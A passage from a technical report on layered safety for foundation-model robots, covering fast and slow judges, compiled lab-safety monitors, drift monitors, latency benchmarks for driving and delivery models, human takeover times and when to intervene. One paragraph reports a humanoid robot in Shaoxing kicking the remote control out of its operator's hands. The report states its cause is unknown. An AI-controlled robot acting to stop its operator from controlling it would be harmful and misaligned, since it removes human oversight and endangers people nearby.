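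The fast stage used an embedding model with 120 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. It ran 20 times a second on a computer small enough for a robot to carry, and it detected anomalies better than GPT-4 reasoning step by step. Sinha and colleagues report that it was 357 times as fast as querying GPT-4 over a network, which implies about 18 s per GPT-4 answer if each fast check took the full 50 ms between checks. They tested the method on written scenarios, on simulated and real drones, and on recreations of real self-driving failures in a driving simulator. Newer judges answer in a few seconds, but a robot still has to plan for the wait.

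*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* still cites the method as one way to build its monitoring layer. It also proposes a similar answer to the slowness of its own decision gate, which is to have the action gate make cautious adjustments until the verdict comes.

The method needs a state in which waiting is safe. Unlike the drone, which can slow its descent, a pouring robot can't slow the falling water. It can wait safely only with the kettle upright, so it would have to stop pouring at every alarm and let the slow model decide whether to start again. The fast detector would trigger the stop, but it measures how unfamiliar a scene is rather than how dangerous. A hand near a mug is common in a kitchen, so the detector might well find a close match among its recordings of people picking up their tea and raise no alarm. It is better suited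 to the rare events Sinha and colleagues designed it for, which a mature system has never recorded.

### Doing the slow thinking beforehand

The robot doesn't have to wait if the slow model finishes before the task starts. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robots in chemistry laboratories, where manuals and handling instructions already contain the safety rules. A language model translates each rule into a fixed set of fields, and a compiler turns the fields into a small program that checks the robot's commands.

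One of their rules concerns hydrochloric acid and forbids mixing it with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in household bleach. The translation has six fields:

- **Type of constraint:** chemical incompatibility.
- **Substances:** hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite.
- **Actions it applies to:** pour, transfer and mix.
- **Condition:** the destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance.
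- **Severity:** high.
- **Response:** block.

At every control step, LabGuard selects the checks that apply to the proposed action, compares them with the current state of the laboratory, and passes, modifies or blocks the action. No language model runs at this point, so the robot doesn't have to wait for one. RoboGuard, by contrast, writes its constraints on site. Some descalers contain hydrochloric acid, so LabGuard's check would also stop the bathroom robot from pouring one into a bucket of bleach, if the robot knew what was in the bucket.

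Yang and colleagues had five people review 203 rules and their paraphrases, a total of 812 examples. They tested translators on rules from a source that the trained versions had not seen, compiled the translations into monitors, and ran a simulated laboratory robot with those monitors. The table gives average percentages over four such tests.

| Translator | Unsafe events | False interventions | Tasks completed |
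|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written text patterns | 34.2 | 8.3 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, without training for the task | 32.4 | 8.7 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, without training for the task | 39.5 | 11.3 | 69.7 |
| LabGuard, built on Qwen3-8B | 23.8 | 6.2 | 81.2 |

The paper's main result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. Compiled monitors were running in both cases, so the fall measures the improvement in translation, not the benefit of the monitors. The untrained small model is also a weak baseline, because it did worse than a set of hand-written text patterns.

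Translation is still the weakest step. The best version matched the reviewers' condition exactly for only 23.1% of the rules, though some of the others may have been close enough to work. The monitor will also apply a wrong condition quickly and reliably every time. But somebody could read through 203 translated rules in a day or two before the robot moves, whereas nobody has time to check a verdict that a judge produces during a pour.

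With a learned controller in the same simulated laboratory, the monitors intervened less than 0.5% of the time and the robot's success rate held up. But the simulator gives the monitors each container's contents, fill level and temperature. A robot in a bathroom would have to work these out itself, and it can't tell bleach from water by looking.

### Checking while the robot moves

A monitor can also work on fresh camera images while the robot carries out its current action chunk. Pan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Corrector*, built one to close the blind spot that chunks create. After each command, a network of about 40 million parameters predicts how the encoded camera image should change. The monitor compares this with how the image actually changed:

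E = 1 − cos(expected change, actual change)

E is near 0 when the two changes point in the same direction. If E stays unusually high for five steps in a row, the system discards the rest of the chunk and has the VLA generate a new one, which it steers back towards the intended motion.

Each check by the monitor takes 27 ms of computing on a data-centre graphics card, mostly to encode the image. The controller waits only 0.008 ms because the check runs while the arm is moving. The test arm carries out ten commands a second, so each check has 100 ms to finish, and all 500 checks that Pan and colleagues measured finished in time.

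The monitor adds only 0.008 ms of delay to the controller, but the robot takes far longer to react to a disturbance. Pan and colleagues estimate that the old commands stop after about 400 ms, because the score has to stay high for five steps. The new chunk takes another 243 ms to compute. A hand moving at 1 m/s covers 40 cm before the robot drops its old plan. Requiring fewer steps would make the monitor faster but also more likely to react to a flicker in the image.

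The method works well for completing tasks. On a real arm, over nine tasks with 20 trials each, the success rate rose from 55.6% to 73.3%. When a person moved the object or the target partway through, it rose from 40.0% to 68.3%. In simulation, Pan and colleagues also compared the method with replanning at regular intervals, with about the same number of calls to the VLA. Regular replanning succeeded in 61.3% of runs, replanning only when the monitor raised an alarm succeeded in 62.4%, and adding the steering raised this to 67.1%. Most of the gain over regular replanning therefore came from steering in response to the alarm.

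The monitor has a basic limitation as a safeguard because it detects departures from the expected motion, not harm. A robot that carries a knife to a baby exactly as planned gets a low score throughout. An alarm might still be useful for telling a slow judge when to look again, since much of what goes wrong in a kitchen begins with something moving unexpectedly.

### A margin that grows as the verdict ages

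In any arrangement, the fast layer often has to act on a verdict that was right a second ago but may now be wrong. Suppose a slow judge reports every two seconds whether an object or a person's hand is on the worktop, and a filter keeps the arm 3 cm from objects and 30 cm from people. If the filter always keeps the arm 30 cm away, the arm may never get past a cereal box. If it uses the latest report, and somebody moves the box and reaches in just after the judge's last picture, the arm may pass 3 cm from their hand.

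A filter can avoid both extremes by letting its trust in the verdict fade. Let p be the system's belief that the thing is a person. Just after a verdict, p is close to 0 or 1. It then drifts towards a cautious default p₀ as the verdict's age t increases:

p(t) = p₀ + (p_last − p₀) e^(−t/T)

The margin is 3 cm + p × 27 cm. With a default of 0.7, a belief of 0.1 after the verdict "object", and T = 2 s, all chosen here for illustration, the margin grows as follows.

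| Age of the verdict "object" | Belief that it is a person | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.10 | 5.7 cm |
| 0.5 s | 0.23 | 9.3 cm |
| 1 s | 0.34 | 12.1 cm |
| 2 s | 0.48 | 15.9 cm |
| 4 s | 0.62 | 19.7 cm |

If the judge stops answering, the arm automatically keeps a larger safety margin. But the designer has to start the clock when the camera takes the picture. If the judge takes half a second to answer, the verdict is already that old when it arrives, so the correct margin is 9.3 cm. A clock started on arrival would give 5.7 cm.

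After the verdict "person", the formula wrongly shrinks the margin from about 27 cm to 22 cm, because the belief drifts down towards 0.7 before the next verdict. A designer could let the margin only grow between verdicts, or keep it at its maximum until the judge reports that the person has gone. An arm that was at a permitted distance a moment ago can also end up inside the margin as it grows. The filter then has to let the arm move away but not closer.

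This protects against verdicts that go out of date over a second or two, but not against a fast reach, because a hand moving at 1 m/s crosses a 12 cm margin in about an eighth of a second. To handle a fast reach, the filter has to measure the hand's speed and react without any verdict. This is also the least tested of the four ways of joining slow and fast components.

### When the layers make the same mistake

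Two safeguards are much better than one only if they fail in different cases. Let A and B each miss one dangerous case in five. The chance that both miss is

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If safeguards A and B each miss 20% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If B misses 60% of the cases that A misses, both miss 12%. If they always fail together, both miss 20%, and the second safeguard adds expense but no protection.

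Many layered systems share parts. In the method of Sinha and colleagues, the fast and slow stages start from the same observation, so a hand hidden behind the kettle is hidden from both. VLA-Corrector's monitor uses the VLA's own vision encoder. Pan and colleagues found that the robot completed 64% of simulated tasks with a separately trained monitor, against 50% with one trained inside the VLA. But the separate monitor still receives its images through that encoder, so if the encoder drops a detail, neither the VLA nor the monitor can react to it.

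*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the head of the company STATE16, gives the example of a warehouse robot that is told to drive to a pallet. An outdated map or a hidden pallet makes an aisle look clear, so the robot's planner proposes a shortcut through it. A check on the instruction passes it because driving to a pallet is harmless. A check on the command may pass it too, because the command is safe according to the map. The robot then drives into an obstacle even though both checks worked as designed.

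His remedy is to also check whether the robot's information is good enough for the action. A robot moving at 1.2 m/s with a latency of 0.25 s and braking at 1.6 m/s² travels 0.30 m before it starts to brake and 0.45 m while braking, so it needs 0.95 m with a 20 cm margin. If something blocks the view and only 0.80 m is confirmed clear, the robot should slow down. At 1 m/s it would need 0.76 m, including the margin. The example is constructed, but it shows that a small correction can be enough once some part of the system detects that the map is out of date.

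*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* says a guardrail should be independent of the model it watches, so that the two are less likely to share errors. The guardrail should not share weights or training objectives with the model, should share as little training data as possible, and should read explicit outputs such as planned paths instead of the model's internal numbers. The paper concedes that this is hard when the guardrail is itself a large model, since models from different companies may have learned from the same data. It calls on researchers to develop ways to measure how independent two models are.

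A different kind of sensor is a simpler way to get independence. A laser scanner or a thermometer in the kettle shares no training data with a VLM and fails for different reasons, such as dirt on the lens or a flat battery. The best partner for a VLM judge is therefore probably a conventional safety device rather than a second VLM. Independent checks do stop more safe tasks in total, because two unrelated checks that each halt 10% of safe tasks will together halt 19%.

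### When the layers disagree

Layers can also interfere with each other. *Modular Safety Guardrails* describes a robot carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks in. A decision gate correctly applies a sensible rule, "no hot objects near children", and rejects the plan, which leaves the robot frozen in the child's path with the pan in its gripper.

The paper's solution is for both gates to use the same quantity. The monitoring layer represents the danger as a zone that moves with the child. The zone's radius is 1.0 m because the pan is hot, whereas 0.3 m would be enough for an ordinary collision. The action gate works out whether it can keep the pan outside that zone. If it can, the decision gate lets the robot continue, more slowly and by another route, to a place farther from the child. The decision gate rejects the plan or asks a person only if the action gate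 reports that it can't keep the distance. Using a shared quantity also prevents each layer from adding its own safety margin until the robot can't do anything.

This thought experiment doesn't cover the hardest case. A child running at 3 m/s across a small kitchen can get within a metre of the pan before the robot has moved out of the way. The action gate would then hand the problem back to a slow gate, or to a person, who would need seconds to answer. The fast layer therefore needs its own prepared response for when it can't meet the limits.

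Monitors and filters can also conflict. If a safety filter changes a command and the drift monitor bases its prediction on the original one, the monitor would treat the change as an error and discard the chunk. The VLA might then propose the same blocked motion again, and the robot could repeat this loop while holding a kettle. Pan and colleagues' monitor bases its prediction on the command the arm actually carried out, which avoids the false alarm as long as the filter passes its changes on. *Modular Safety Guardrails* also suggests training the planner to stop proposing what the gates keep rejecting.

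Designers also have to decide which layer takes priority when the two conflict. In the two-gate design, the action gate can override the slow layer because only the action gate is fast enough to intervene at the last moment. But it is also the layer least able to interpret the scene. It can steer a kettle around a child but over an open laptop if the slow layer hasn't marked the laptop as a hazard.

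## How long a decision takes and what the delay costs

When a slow model marks the open laptop as a hazard, the mark helps only if the robot receives it before the kettle reaches the laptop. Most tests of a robot's judgement don't measure this, because the simulator pauses while the model computes its answer. A model that needs a minute to find the right answer therefore scores as well as one that needs a tenth of a second. Researchers have recently started to let time run while the model computes, first on simulated streets and then with a real van.

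### The same streets with the world paused and running

*RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent general-purpose vision-language models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on steering a simulated delivery robot through a city. At each step the model gets a camera image with seven numbered spots marked on the ground, some frames from the robot's last movement, and a text giving the robot's position, its next goal and the traffic rules. The model picks one of 16 actions, which are moves of 1, 2 or 4 m, turns, and waits of one to three seconds. The robot does not start an action until the complete answer has arrived.

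Each model controlled a robot on the same 36 routes twice, with the streets at their busiest. In one version, the simulator paused while the model computed its next action. In the other, pedestrians, cars and traffic lights kept going. A run counted as safe only if the robot arrived without a collision, a traffic violation or contact with a trip hazard, oil or water. The table gives averages over the 288 runs in each version.

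| Measure | World paused | World running |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Runs that reached it safely | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| – while the robot was acting | 3.31 | 6.38 |
| – while the model was deciding | 0 | 34.31 |
| Decisions per run | 46.4 | 59.7 |
| Runs ended by a vehicle | 25 | 17 |

Arrival counts alone would not have revealed a problem. The safe-arrival figure is strict, because touching a puddle makes a run unsafe even though puddles don't affect the robot's movement. The average run in the moving world touched 1.79 hazards, and few runs would have been safe even without collisions. The worst accidents, in which a vehicle hit the robot and ended the run, did not become more common. They caused every failure to arrive in both versions, 25 with the world paused and 17 with it running, a difference that could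 easily be chance.

The ranking of the models changed as well. With the world paused, a model called Inkling had the fewest collisions (1.22 per run), and Grok 4.6 also did well (2.69). With the world running, Grok had the most (78.36) and Claude Fable 5.1 had the fewest (18.94). A developer who relied on the paused results could have picked the model with the most collisions when the world was running.

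About 84% of the collisions in the running world happened while the model was deciding. Collisions while the robot was acting roughly doubled, from 3.31 to 6.38, partly because the robot made more decisions. Per 100 decisions, they rose from about 7 to about 11. Some rise is to be expected if the model picks an action from an image several seconds old. The model took 18.9 s on average to answer, long enough for somebody walking at 1.6 m/s to cover 30 m.

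The two versions also had different prompts. In the running version, the prompt warned the models that the world would keep moving and that longer moves carried more risk. The models responded with shorter moves, and the share of 4 m moves fell from 28.4% to 14.1%. With shorter moves, the robot spends less time walking blind on each one, but it needs more of them to cover the same route and stops to think before each. The warning may therefore have added to the collisions.

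### What the simulated pedestrians do to the result

Real people usually walk round a robot standing on the pavement. If the simulated pedestrians don't, the 34 collisions per run that happened while the robot was deciding mostly measure how long it stood in the way.

Xu and colleagues describe the pedestrians as scripted, walking at varied speeds, and give no rule for avoiding a robot. They built the test on an existing simulator, *SimWorld* (2025), in which pedestrians react to vehicles and traffic signals and avoid others only at intersections. In a sister simulator, *SimWorld-Robotics* (2025), pedestrians follow a fixed path and stop only for traffic lights. These simulators are indirect evidence of how the test's pedestrians behave, because the test may use its own scripts. By contrast, *MetaUrban* (2024) plans its pedestrians' paths so that they don't collide, and in *SidewalkBench*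 (2026) pedestrians change their behaviour depending on their position relative to the robot.

The collision counts also support this. Each model's thinking time in an average run is its time per decision multiplied by its number of decisions. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 5 minutes thinking and had one collision for every 24 s of it. Grok spent about 43 minutes and had one for every 36 s. All eight models had one collision for every 20 to 40 s of thinking, although their total thinking time differs ninefold. This is roughly what would happen if people bumped into an obstacle at a steady rate.

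The simulator further inflates the totals because it can count one long contact, such as a pedestrian pressing against the robot, as several collisions. Even the "acting" figure includes some collisions with a robot standing still, because it covers the six-second recovery after each accident.

The twelvefold increase is therefore a poor estimate of how much more dangerous a slow robot would be on a real pavement. The increase in collisions while the robot is acting is better evidence, and it is far smaller. But standing still can also cause harm. A robot that stops halfway over a crossing to compute its next move may still be there when the lights change, and a person can walk into a robot that is holding a full kettle.

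### When more reasoning helps

Most of these models have a setting for how long they reason before answering. Xu and colleagues repeated the running version at three settings. Moving all eight models from their default to their highest setting raised collisions from 40.7 to 62.0 per run and cut safe arrivals from 0.7% to none. The whole increase came from collisions while the models were deciding, which rose from 34.3 to 56.1, so the doubt about the pedestrians applies here too. Collisions while they were acting fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9.

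The models behind that average differ greatly, and the table shows four of them. The default is the lowest setting for GPT-5.6 Sol and the middle setting for the other three.

| Model | Setting | Seconds per decision | Collisions while acting | Collisions while deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | lowest | 3.5 | 24.3 | 13.9 |
| | middle | 5.2 | 8.9 | 12.0 |
| | highest | 24.2 | 1.8 | 44.7 |
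| Claude Fable 5.1 | lowest | 2.8 | 6.0 | 19.3 |
| | middle | 5.8 | 5.4 | 13.6 |
| | highest | 51.9 | 4.2 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | lowest | 10.2 | 7.5 | 29.2 |
| | middle | 9.3 | 3.6 | 24.6 |
| | highest | 13.0 | 2.5 | 29.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | lowest | 6.4 | 3.3 | 16.6 |
| | middle | 7.7 | 8.0 | 21.8 |
| | highest | 14.6 | 17.0 | 34.8 |

Sonnet benefited most from slower judgement. With more reasoning it chose much safer actions, and its collisions while acting fell from 24.3 to 1.8. Fable gained little. It took nine times as long at the highest reasoning setting as at the middle one, but advanced only 1.88 m per decision instead of 1.69 m. Astra got worse at both. Each figure comes from only 36 runs, and when Xu and colleagues repeated some routes with different pedestrians, one model's collisions varied by more than a third of the average, so small differences mean little.

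The fastest setting was not the safest for Sonnet or Fable. Fable at its lowest setting needed 113.6 decisions per run, twice as many as at its default, because it kept turning and waiting, and it had more collisions in total. A quick answer can lose time if the robot then has to ask again.

A model can also learn to allow for its own delay. Xu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with every decision taking three seconds. Its training examples came first from a route planner that knew each pedestrian's walking speed, and then from the model's own attempts. On new maps, with the same delay, the trained model had 2.0 collisions per 100 m and reached the destination in 87.5% of runs, compared with 17.8 and 25% for the same model without this training. The test used the least crowded streets and only 16 routes, each run twice. The trained model also moved almost five times as far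 per decision, so it spent less time standing in the way.

### What happens when a command comes too late

Unlike a delivery robot, a car at speed can't stop to compute its next plan, so its controller needs a rule for what to do when that plan is late. The simplest rule is to repeat the last command.

In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) timed a range of driving models on one graphics card. Conventional driving networks took 63 to 85 ms per plan, while every vision-language-action (VLA) model and every world model took 0.49 to 4.1 s. They then ran several models in a driving simulator with a 500 ms deadline. If a model missed the deadline, the car repeated its previous command.

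SimLingo, a VLA that needs about 600 ms to produce a plan, normally finished every route in one of the simulated towns without a collision. With the deadline, it covered 48% of the route length there and collided on 80% of the routes. It kept applying old steering and pedal commands even if the road bent or traffic slowed. ORION, another VLA, needs about a second. It completed 97% of its routes without a deadline, but with one it missed all 36,000 of its deadlines and never left the start. The same rule affected the two models differently, presumably because some of SimLingo's plans arrived in time and none of ORION's did. With a stricter deadline of 200 ms, SimLingo did not move either. Counting only collisions would give both stationary cars a perfect safety record.

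The error grows faster than the delay. If the repeated command has the car accelerating by Δa more than it should, after a time t the car is out of position by

½ × Δa × t²

An error of 1 m/s² puts the car 12.5 cm off after half a second and 2 m off after two seconds.

Old images did much less harm than old commands. Huang and colleagues froze the cameras in random bursts of up to three seconds but let the models keep planning with the car's current speed and position. SimLingo still had no collisions. Another model, TCP, collided on up to 20% of routes, up from 7%. The comparison is imperfect because the images froze only in bursts, while the deadline applied all the time. But it suggests that a controller should steer along the latest plan using fresh measurements of the car's position, and never just replay an old command.

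#### A real van with added delay

Huang and colleagues then tried five models on a full-size electric van, at up to 4 m/s, with a safety driver who kept a foot over the brake. The route was 143 m of quiet road with one right turn. The van corrected its path towards the latest plan 100 times a second. The team set a deadline of 1.2 s from the camera image to the finished plan.

| Model | Cameras | Benchmark score (of 100) | Image to plan, slow cases | Trips completed |
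|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVA | front | 91.2 | 1.58 s | 0 of 5 |
| ReCogDrive | front | 90.4 | 1.20 s | 0 of 5 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | front | 90.3 | 1.01 s | 4 of 5 |
| LTF | front and sides | 84.1 | 0.77 s | 5 of 5 |
| Latent-WAM | front and sides | – | 0.88 s | 5 of 5 |

"Slow cases" means that 95% of plans were faster. The two models with the best scores on recorded drives were also the slowest, and neither finished a trip. Speed may not be the only reason, because the models' cameras also differed. When the researchers blacked out LTF's side cameras, it failed both of its trips. ReCogDrive missed the deadline by only 4 ms, which Huang and colleagues agree is too little to explain five failures.

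In a cleaner test, they changed only the delay, holding back each of LTF's finished plans for an extra 0.5, 1 or 2 s. With 0.5 s added, the van drove smoothly. With 1 s, it completed all three trips, but the steering was jerky. With 2 s, the plans were nearly 4 s old, and the safety driver had to take over on both trips because the van was leaving its lane.

So the van could follow a road with plans more than two seconds old. This is little evidence that it could stop for a person, because the road had not changed since the camera took the picture. At 4 m/s, a van acting on an image 2.34 s old (the median with 1 s added) travels over 9 m before it starts to react to someone who has just stepped out.

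The van also showed that a model's quoted computing time can understate the actual delay. DriveVA took 1.03 s to compute a plan, but 1.50 s passed between the image and the finished plan, mostly because the images had to be prepared, encoded and decoded. By the time the van was using a plan, the image behind it was typically 2.26 s old. Running the van's usual display tools also raised ReCogDrive's computing time from about 0.6 to 1.3 s.

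Huang and colleagues also prove that further training cannot remove the effect of delay. A model can learn to predict what follows from the last image, such as where a pedestrian walking at a steady speed will be. This fits the gains Xu and colleagues got from training. But the model can't respond to something that starts after the image was taken, such as a hand reaching for the mug.

### Moving while the model computes

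Most robot arms keep moving between decisions by carrying out an action chunk, a short sequence of commands, while the model works out the next one. The two chunks are hard to join because the model plans the new one from an image taken while the old one was still running. The new chunk may therefore begin where the arm was a quarter of a second earlier and make the arm jerk backwards.

In 2025, Kevin Black, Manuel Galliker and Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence proposed a fix called real-time chunking. The model generates a new chunk that starts with the commands the arm will carry out during the computation, and the method steers the rest towards the old chunk so that the motion stays smooth. It works without retraining on models that build up a chunk by gradually refining random numbers.

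Later methods look further ahead. VLASH (2025) gives the model an estimate of where the robot will be when the next chunk of actions begins, and FutureRTC (2026) also bases the new chunk on a prediction of the future. A person's movements are harder to predict than the arm's, because the robot knows which commands it is about to carry out.

These methods hide the delay from anyone watching the arm, but the arm is still committed to the old plan. Take a model that needs 0.25 s per chunk and starts the next computation as soon as it finishes the last. At 50 commands a second, 13 commands are already fixed when each computation begins. If a hand appears just after the camera has taken its picture, the model won't see it until the next picture, 0.25 s later, and the arm won't respond for another 0.25 s. So the worst-case delay is twice the computing time:

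worst-case delay = time between pictures + computing time = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 s

If the model starts a new chunk only once a second, the worst case is 1.25 s.

The old chunk also limits what the next decision can do. Suppose its fixed commands start to tilt the kettle. Before they ran, the model could have avoided pouring. Half a second later the water is running, and the best the model can do is tilt the kettle back. An arm that is already moving fast also needs time to slow down, whatever the new chunk contains. In *RT-SAFE*, a 4 m move takes two seconds, and the model can't revise it halfway.

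Real-time chunking keeps a robot's motion smooth by steering each new chunk of actions towards the previous one. This can be unsafe when the previous plan has just become dangerous, for example because a hand has moved into the robot's path. A safeguard therefore needs to be able to discard commands the robot has already committed to. A filter that checks each command just before it reaches the motors can do this, but a judge that only influences the next chunk can't.

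### How quickly a person can step in

Developers often rely on a human supervisor when the robot's own safeguards may be too slow. People are much better than a fast filter at recognising that a child is about to grab something, but they also need time.

The best measurements come from driving. Marc Green's 2000 review of braking studies, *How Long Does It Take to Stop?*, gives a reaction time of about 0.7 s for drivers who expect to brake and about 1.5 s for those who are surprised. A supervisor who isn't steering must first notice the problem and take control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of people taking over from automated driving systems and found that they took about 2.7 s on average, though averages in individual experiments ranged from under a second to almost 20 s. People were faster when the situation was urgent and slower when they were holding a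 phone.

The table applies the stopping formula from the start of the report to these times, for a robot that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s².

| Who or what decides | Delay | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Small network on the robot | 0.05 s | 0.30 m |
| Person expecting to stop it | 0.7 s | 0.95 m |
| Person taken by surprise | 1.5 s | 1.75 m |
| Surprised person on a remote link | 1.8 s | 2.05 m |
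| Average takeover from automated driving | 2.7 s | 2.95 m |
| Large VLM judge | 3 s | 3.25 m |

The remote link in the table is assumed to add 0.3 s, and little of that comes from distance. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so the round trip to an operator 1,000 km away adds only 10 ms. Most of the delay comes from encoding, sending and decoding the video and from the wireless connection, whose delay can vary from moment to moment. The van's software spent almost half a second preparing images and passing on plans, all within the vehicle. A remote operator is therefore best used for questions that can wait, such as whether to start pouring while somebody stands nearby.

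Even a supervisor next to the robot couldn't protect a hand moving under the kettle. The robot has to start righting the kettle 0.5 s before the hand arrives, so a supervisor who needs 0.7 s to respond must spot the hand 1.2 s ahead. At 1 m/s, the hand would still be 1.2 m away, farther than an arm can reach.

Supervision works better when the person is ready and the robot is slow. The van's safety driver took over whenever the van left its lane, and any touch of the brake, accelerator or steering wheel switched the controller off at once. Huang and colleagues counted these takeovers but didn't time them, so we don't know how much time the driver had to spare.

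A supervisor also needs to keep hold of the controls. In September 2026, a humanoid robot at a public demonstration in Shaoxing, China, kicked at the engineer operating it. According to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency that relied on Fox News and social media videos, he dodged the first kick, but seconds later a second knocked the remote control out of his hands. He moved away, picked it up and regained control. Nobody reported any injuries.

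Neither the developer nor the authorities have announced a cause. It could have been a technical fault, a control system error or something else, so the case isn't evidence about how AI models behave. But it shows that a takeover time measured with a driver's hands near the wheel can be far too optimistic. For a few seconds, the engineer couldn't have stopped the robot with the remote control however quickly he reacted. Industrial robots often have a switch that the operator must keep pressed to prevent the robot from stopping. Knocking a control like that out of the engineer's hands would have triggered a stop. A second person with a stop button, standing out of the robot's reach, would also have helped.

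## When to intervene: the last safe moment and the price of false alarms

A person holding a stop button and the designer of a safety filter or monitor both have to decide when to stop the robot. If the stop comes too late, it can't prevent the harm. If it comes too early, it usually interrupts harmless work, because most hands that come near a mug never end up under the kettle. Ideally, a safeguard would wait until the last moment when it could still prevent the harm, because it would then have the most information it could use, but to do that it has to recognise that moment.

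### Finding the last safe moment in a video

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested whether AI models can recognise the last safe moment to intervene. Their benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, is Google DeepMind's successor to the one Sermanet and colleagues built for robot constitutions. One part has 287 video clips, each 5 to 10 seconds long, in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. A video generator made them from real reports of injuries treated in American hospitals. Five people watched each clip and marked the last time at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. The models then answered the same question.

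The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was off by 0.75 s on average. Its answer was within half a second of the human one in 56% of clips. Even if it missed by the full half second in all of those, its error in the other 44% must have averaged more than a second.

The robot has to start righting the kettle 0.5 s before the hand arrives, so if it started 0.75 s too late, it would still be pouring when the hand was under the spout.

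The average also weights early and late answers equally, although an answer 0.4 s early causes an interruption and one 0.4 s late can cause a burn. Jindal and colleagues partly address this by counting how often a model answered up to half a second before the human time (proactive) or up to half a second after it (reactive). Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to be more proactive than GPT-5.

Some of the 0.75 s may come from disagreement among the human raters. Jindal and colleagues kept only clips on which the five raters' times had a standard deviation below one second, so the raters could still differ by a good fraction of a second on a clip that passed. The filter also removed the clips on which people disagreed most, which are probably the ones where the last safe moment is hardest to find. Only 94 of the 287 clips show a realistic injury, so the timing score may come from those alone. The other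 193 look as if they might lead to an injury but don't, which makes them useful for testing false alarms.

The test is easier than a robot's job in one respect, because the clip runs through to the unsafe state. A model can find the accident and work backwards, whereas a robot has to decide before it knows whether there will be an accident. The test is also vague, because the last safe moment depends on how far away the robot is, how fast it moves and how long it takes to react. A rater imagining "a humanoid robot" has to guess all of these.

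Smaller and faster models, the kind that would fit on a robot, generally did worse across the benchmark. GPT-5-mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5 at naming the likeliest injury in a written scenario and 19% lower at recognising severe ones. Large models were also less accurate at recognising risks from video than from text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. The models date from September 2025 and their makers have since replaced them, so newer ones may well do better. The timing score doesn't account for how long a model takes to answer.

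### Learning which actions the robot can undo

Other methods estimate whether the robot could undo its next action. Researchers developed them for reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error and somebody has to reset the scene whenever the robot gets stuck.

*Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two controllers together, one to do the task and the other to put everything back where it started. The second controller also learns to estimate how well it could get back after taking a given action in a given state. If this value falls below a threshold for a proposed action, the system abandons the attempt and the second controller restores the scene. The system learns several copies of the estimate and can be more careful where they disagree. In simulation, this method greatly reduced the number of resets that a person had to do. The learned value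 closely resembles a safety filter's value function, but it measures whether the robot can still get back to the start instead of whether it can still avoid failure.

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, found a way to learn reversibility from recordings, with no labels at all. Take two images, s and s′, that often appear in the same recording, and let

ψ(s, s′) = the probability that s came before s′

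ψ is the share of recordings in which one image comes before another. If a mug appears on the shelf before it appears on the table in 52 recordings out of 100, ψ is 0.52 and the robot can evidently move the mug both ways. If an intact mug comes before a broken one in all 100, ψ is 1 and the change probably goes only one way. A network can learn ψ by guessing the order of shuffled images. The robot then rejects an action if ψ for the images before and after it is too close to 1. One test of this method used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there.

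Later, in *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents to recognise irreversible states, such as an object having fallen off the table, and to call a person only when in one. The training needs few human labels because the method chooses which states to ask about.

These methods could warn a household robot that it is about to let go of something, but they don't identify harm. Pouring tea, slicing bread and cracking an egg are all irreversible, and a robot that avoided them would be useless in a kitchen. Harm can also occur without any visible sign that something irreversible has happened. After a scald, the person draws their hand back, and the camera image may look just as it did before the pour. The bathroom robot's bucket also looks much the same when it is giving off chlorine.

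The recordings are another source of error. If the robot always washes up after dinner, clean plates always follow dirty ones and ψ is close to 1, even though a clean plate can get dirty again. A network also can't learn that scalds are irreversible unless the recordings include scalds.

An estimate of reversibility is more useful as a measure of how bad a mistake would be. A robot could accept a fairly uncertain action if it can undo it, but require more evidence before letting go of a full cup.

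### Weighing an interruption against an injury

Let p be the probability that harm follows if the safeguard does nothing, H the size of that harm and C the cost of interrupting. Interrupting is worthwhile when

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C/H

If a broken mug is as bad as 20 needless pauses, the robot should pause whenever the chance of breaking it is above 5%. If a scald is as bad as 10,000 pauses, it should pause whenever the chance of a scald is above 0.01%. Nobody can really measure a scald in pauses, but any threshold implies an exchange rate between the two, so the designer has picked one even if they never wrote it down.

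The rule is correct when this is the last chance to act and acting will work. Before then, the safeguard can wait for more information. Suppose that 100 hands come near the worktop during pours and that two of them would end up under the water. Just over a second before contact with the water, the monitor can't tell which two are at risk. Half a second later, most of the hands have clearly moved away. Very late, the monitor can identify exactly which two will be under the water, but it can no longer stop all of it. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

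| Robot starts righting the kettle | Pours interrupted | Scalds prevented | Net benefit if a scald equals 100 pauses | Net benefit if a scald equals 1,000 pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s before the hand arrives | 100 | 2 | 100 | 1,900 |
| 0.7 s before | 10 | 1.9 | 180 | 1,890 |
| 0.4 s before | 2 | 1 | 98 | 998 |

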